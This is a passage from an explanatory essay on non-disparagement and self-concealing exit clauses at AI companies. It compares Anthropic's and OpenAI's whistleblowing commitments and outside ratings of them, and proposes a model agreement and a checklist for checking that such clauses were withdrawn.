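Anthropic has made the clearest public commitment about these clauses in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which explains how the company will manage catastrophic risks from its models. In the version of 8 July 2026, Anthropic promises current, former and prospective staff that it will not bind them to any ban on criticism that could "impede or discourage them" from speaking publicly about safety. If it does offer an agreement that bans criticism, the ban will not prevent the person from raising safety concerns, "nor will it preclude disclosure of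 the existence of that clause".

The last part rules out self-concealing clauses, at least for the promise not to criticise. Under this policy, Ruth could tell the reporter, "I promised not to criticise them," and Anthropic could still keep the size of her severance private.

The policy doesn't forbid all non-disparagement clauses. Anthropic could still pay Ruth not to criticise its products or managers. The promise also doesn't define "safety concerns". If she said that a manager had bullied the testers into finishing early, she might be raising a safety concern, complaining about a manager, or both. The word "discourage" helps, because a clause vague enough to make her hesitate arguably breaks the promise even if Anthropic would never enforce it.

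The promise is also part of a policy, not Ruth's contract. Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and list the changes, but the list is not always detailed enough to track changes to a single promise. For example, the October 2024 version already included this promise, but its entry in the list mentions only new procedures for internal governance.

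*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published safety framework, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law would help Ruth only if the framework Anthropic publishes to comply with it includes the promise.

If she still works there, she can also use the procedure Anthropic has published for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, because a self-concealing clause would be such a breach. Any employee who knew that the company had offered a colleague one of the old severance agreements could report it anonymously. Staff can choose between at least two recipients, one of whom must be an executive who does not work under the officer in charge of the policy. If the report is about that officer, one recipient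 must be a board member.

This is an improvement on what an Anthropic employee described in July 2024, when reports went to the responsible officer, McCandlish, or to a board member, Daniela Amodei. Participants in the discussion doubted that staff would feel comfortable complaining to her about the chief executive, Dario Amodei, because he is her brother. The employee offered to suggest adding another board member.

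Anthropic has accepted most of the first principle in the June 2024 letter and part of the second. Its anonymous process sends reports to people inside the company or on its board, but not to a regulator or an independent organisation. The policy does not promise to protect people who publish confidential information after the process fails.

### What the other companies publish

OpenAI has published the broadest policy on raising concerns, its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024). The AI Whistleblower Initiative dates the first version to April 2024, but the copy on OpenAI's website is marked October, after the scandal over OpenAI's exit agreements. In that copy, OpenAI told staff they had a responsibility to speak up if they suspected misconduct.

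OpenAI announced a revised version of its *Raising Concerns Policy* on 12 January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). The policy asks staff to report anything that might break a law or a company policy, as well as serious dangers to the health or safety of customers, the public or the company itself. Ruth's warning about a dangerous but lawful model would fall under serious dangers. The policy forbids retaliation for concerns raised in good faith and allows anonymous reports.

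Anthropic's published procedure covers less. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, it applies only to suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it had not made public. Outside research partners and testing organisations do seem able to use the procedure, which could matter to an evaluator who learns something from Anthropic's staff that the company would not welcome. The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* treated OpenAI's revision as a step ahead of its competitor, but also reported that both companies had lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that the laws could expose trade secrets. A company has a reason to prefer its own policy to a law, because it can change the policy more easily.

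Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published no whistleblowing policy when the AI Whistleblower Initiative reviewed OpenAI's new one in early 2026. They may still have good internal procedures. Google says its staff can take concerns to senior leaders through dedicated channels, and SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel. But outsiders can't tell whether an unpublished policy covers former staff or what happens if a report concerns the chief executive, and recruits can't easily find out before accepting a job.

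These policies also serve a different purpose from a promise about non-disparagement. Ruth can learn from them whom she can approach inside the company and that it should not punish her for doing so. After she leaves, she mainly needs to know what she can say in public. Of these companies, only Anthropic is known to have addressed that in a standing public policy.

### How outsiders rate the policies

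In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025) began a campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. In *Call on AI companies*, it rated six leading companies and found that only OpenAI had published any such policy at the time. The Information reports that an unnamed company sent the initiative a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asked companies about their whistleblowing policies in November 2025 as part of a survey (*Whistleblowing policies*, 2025). OpenAI pointed to its public policy. At least two others said they had a policy but kept it private, and one preferred not to answer.

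Under the AI Whistleblower Initiative's ratings, a company that publishes a weak policy could score above one that keeps a strong policy private. The initiative explains that it can assess a system only once it is public, and that its framework does not measure how well the system works. Publishing a weak policy still has some value, because people can then read and criticise it. The initiative evaluated OpenAI's 2024 policy and sent the company its findings before the revised version appeared, though OpenAI said it had already started the revision.

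Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54% overall and 75% on governance. Because the scores cover whole frameworks, they are weak evidence of whether staff can speak. They also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy.

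Stelling and colleagues warn that a documented commitment may not reflect what a company does. OpenAI had a policy against retaliation when it dismissed the three safety researchers in 2026, but an outsider can't tell from the policy whether the company broke it. The initiative therefore wants companies to go on to publish evidence of how well their systems work. For example, a company could report how many concerns it received in a year, how many it upheld, and how many of the people who raised them still worked there a year later.

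None of these ratings covers exit agreements, so a company could earn the top rating for its whistleblowing policy and still ask everyone who leaves to sign a self-concealing clause.

### A clause that does not hide itself

A company can protect its secrets without hiding the agreement that protects them. Anthropic does something similar in its risk reports. It may remove sensitive passages from the public version, but it has promised to disclose that each redaction exists. It also forbids the reports' outside reviewers to reveal confidential information, but lets them publish concerns about the report or Anthropic's conduct during the review.

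The same approach would work for employees. A company's lawyers would need to adapt the wording below to local law, and in the United States they should add the notice about trade-secret immunity.

> 1. You will keep secret the company's unpublished technical, security, customer and business information.
> 2. This agreement is not secret. You may tell anyone that you signed it and what it requires of you. Only the amount of any payment is confidential.
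> 3. You may criticise the company, as long as you do not reveal information that paragraph 1 protects.
> 4. You may report a suspected breach of law, or a serious danger to the public, to a responsible authority in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union. You may give it the information it needs, and you do not have to tell the company.
> 5. The company will not reduce your vested equity, or exclude you from a share sale, because you did something that this agreement allows.
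> 6. This agreement replaces any earlier promise you made to the company about secrecy or criticism. Only a document that you and the company have both signed can change it.

Under this agreement, Ruth still can't give her test result to a newspaper, but she can give it to a regulator. She can also say publicly that the safety policy is too weak, and she can tell the reporter what she signed.

Paragraph 2 is necessary because companies define confidential information so broadly that a worried signer might think it covers the agreement itself. Paragraph 4 names particular places because OpenAI's carve-out covered only American agencies, while a carve-out for every government would let someone give a model's design to a hostile one. Paragraph 4 also covers dangers that break no law, which most of the American rules leave out. Paragraph 5 deals with both of OpenAI's threats, to cancel equity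 and to block its sale.

The clause does not go as far as the fourth principle of the June 2024 letter, because it never allows Ruth to publish confidential information. A company that accepted that principle could add a paragraph allowing publication when an authority has failed to act, similar to the European rules.

Some companies will still want to pay for a promise not to criticise, especially after a bitter dismissal. They could replace paragraph 3 with a narrow promise and keep the rest. One participant in the discussion of Anthropic's agreements suggested a contract in which a person agrees not to complain about losing the job. The person could disclose the agreement, and could still criticise the company years later over something in the news. This would address what is usually the employer's main worry, an angry account of the dismissal, without silencing a safety researcher for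 life.

### Checking a withdrawal

A reporter who hears that a company has dropped its clauses can start by asking whether everyone who signed one may now say that they signed it, and whether the company has told each of them so in writing. A company that has really withdrawn the clauses loses nothing by answering yes to both.

Checking the answer takes documents. A current employment contract is not enough. When Anthropic's clauses came to light, one employee reported having read their own contract carefully and found nothing of the kind. Someone else pointed out that OpenAI's staff could have said the same, because they first saw the clause on the way out. An outsider would need:

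- every version of the employment contract, confidentiality agreement, exit agreement and settlement template that the company has used since it introduced the clause, with dates
- the equity plan, the founding documents of any company that holds staff equity, and the rules on who can take part in share sales
- the full text of every notice to people who had signed, including any differences between them
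- the written permission to reveal that the clause existed, if the notices don't contain it
- the amendment that the company has offered to people with existing contracts
- the number of people who signed, the number who received each kind of notice, and the number the company left out, with its reasons
- a statement from an outside lawyer or auditor who has checked these documents and numbers against the company's own records

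The company could publish nearly all of this without naming anyone or revealing a trade secret. Anthropic already promises that about once a year it will commission a review of whether it has followed the main procedures in its Responsible Scaling Policy. It could ask the reviewer to check its exit agreements too.

The numbers would be especially useful to people trying to interpret silence. Suppose 500 people signed, 440 received a waiver that also covered the secrecy, 40 had mutual clauses that the company kept, and the company could not find the other 20. If a reporter picked one of the 500 at random, there would be a 12% chance that this person was still under the clause or did not know the company had withdrawn it. If the company announced only that it had "released former employees", the reporter would have to guess that chance.
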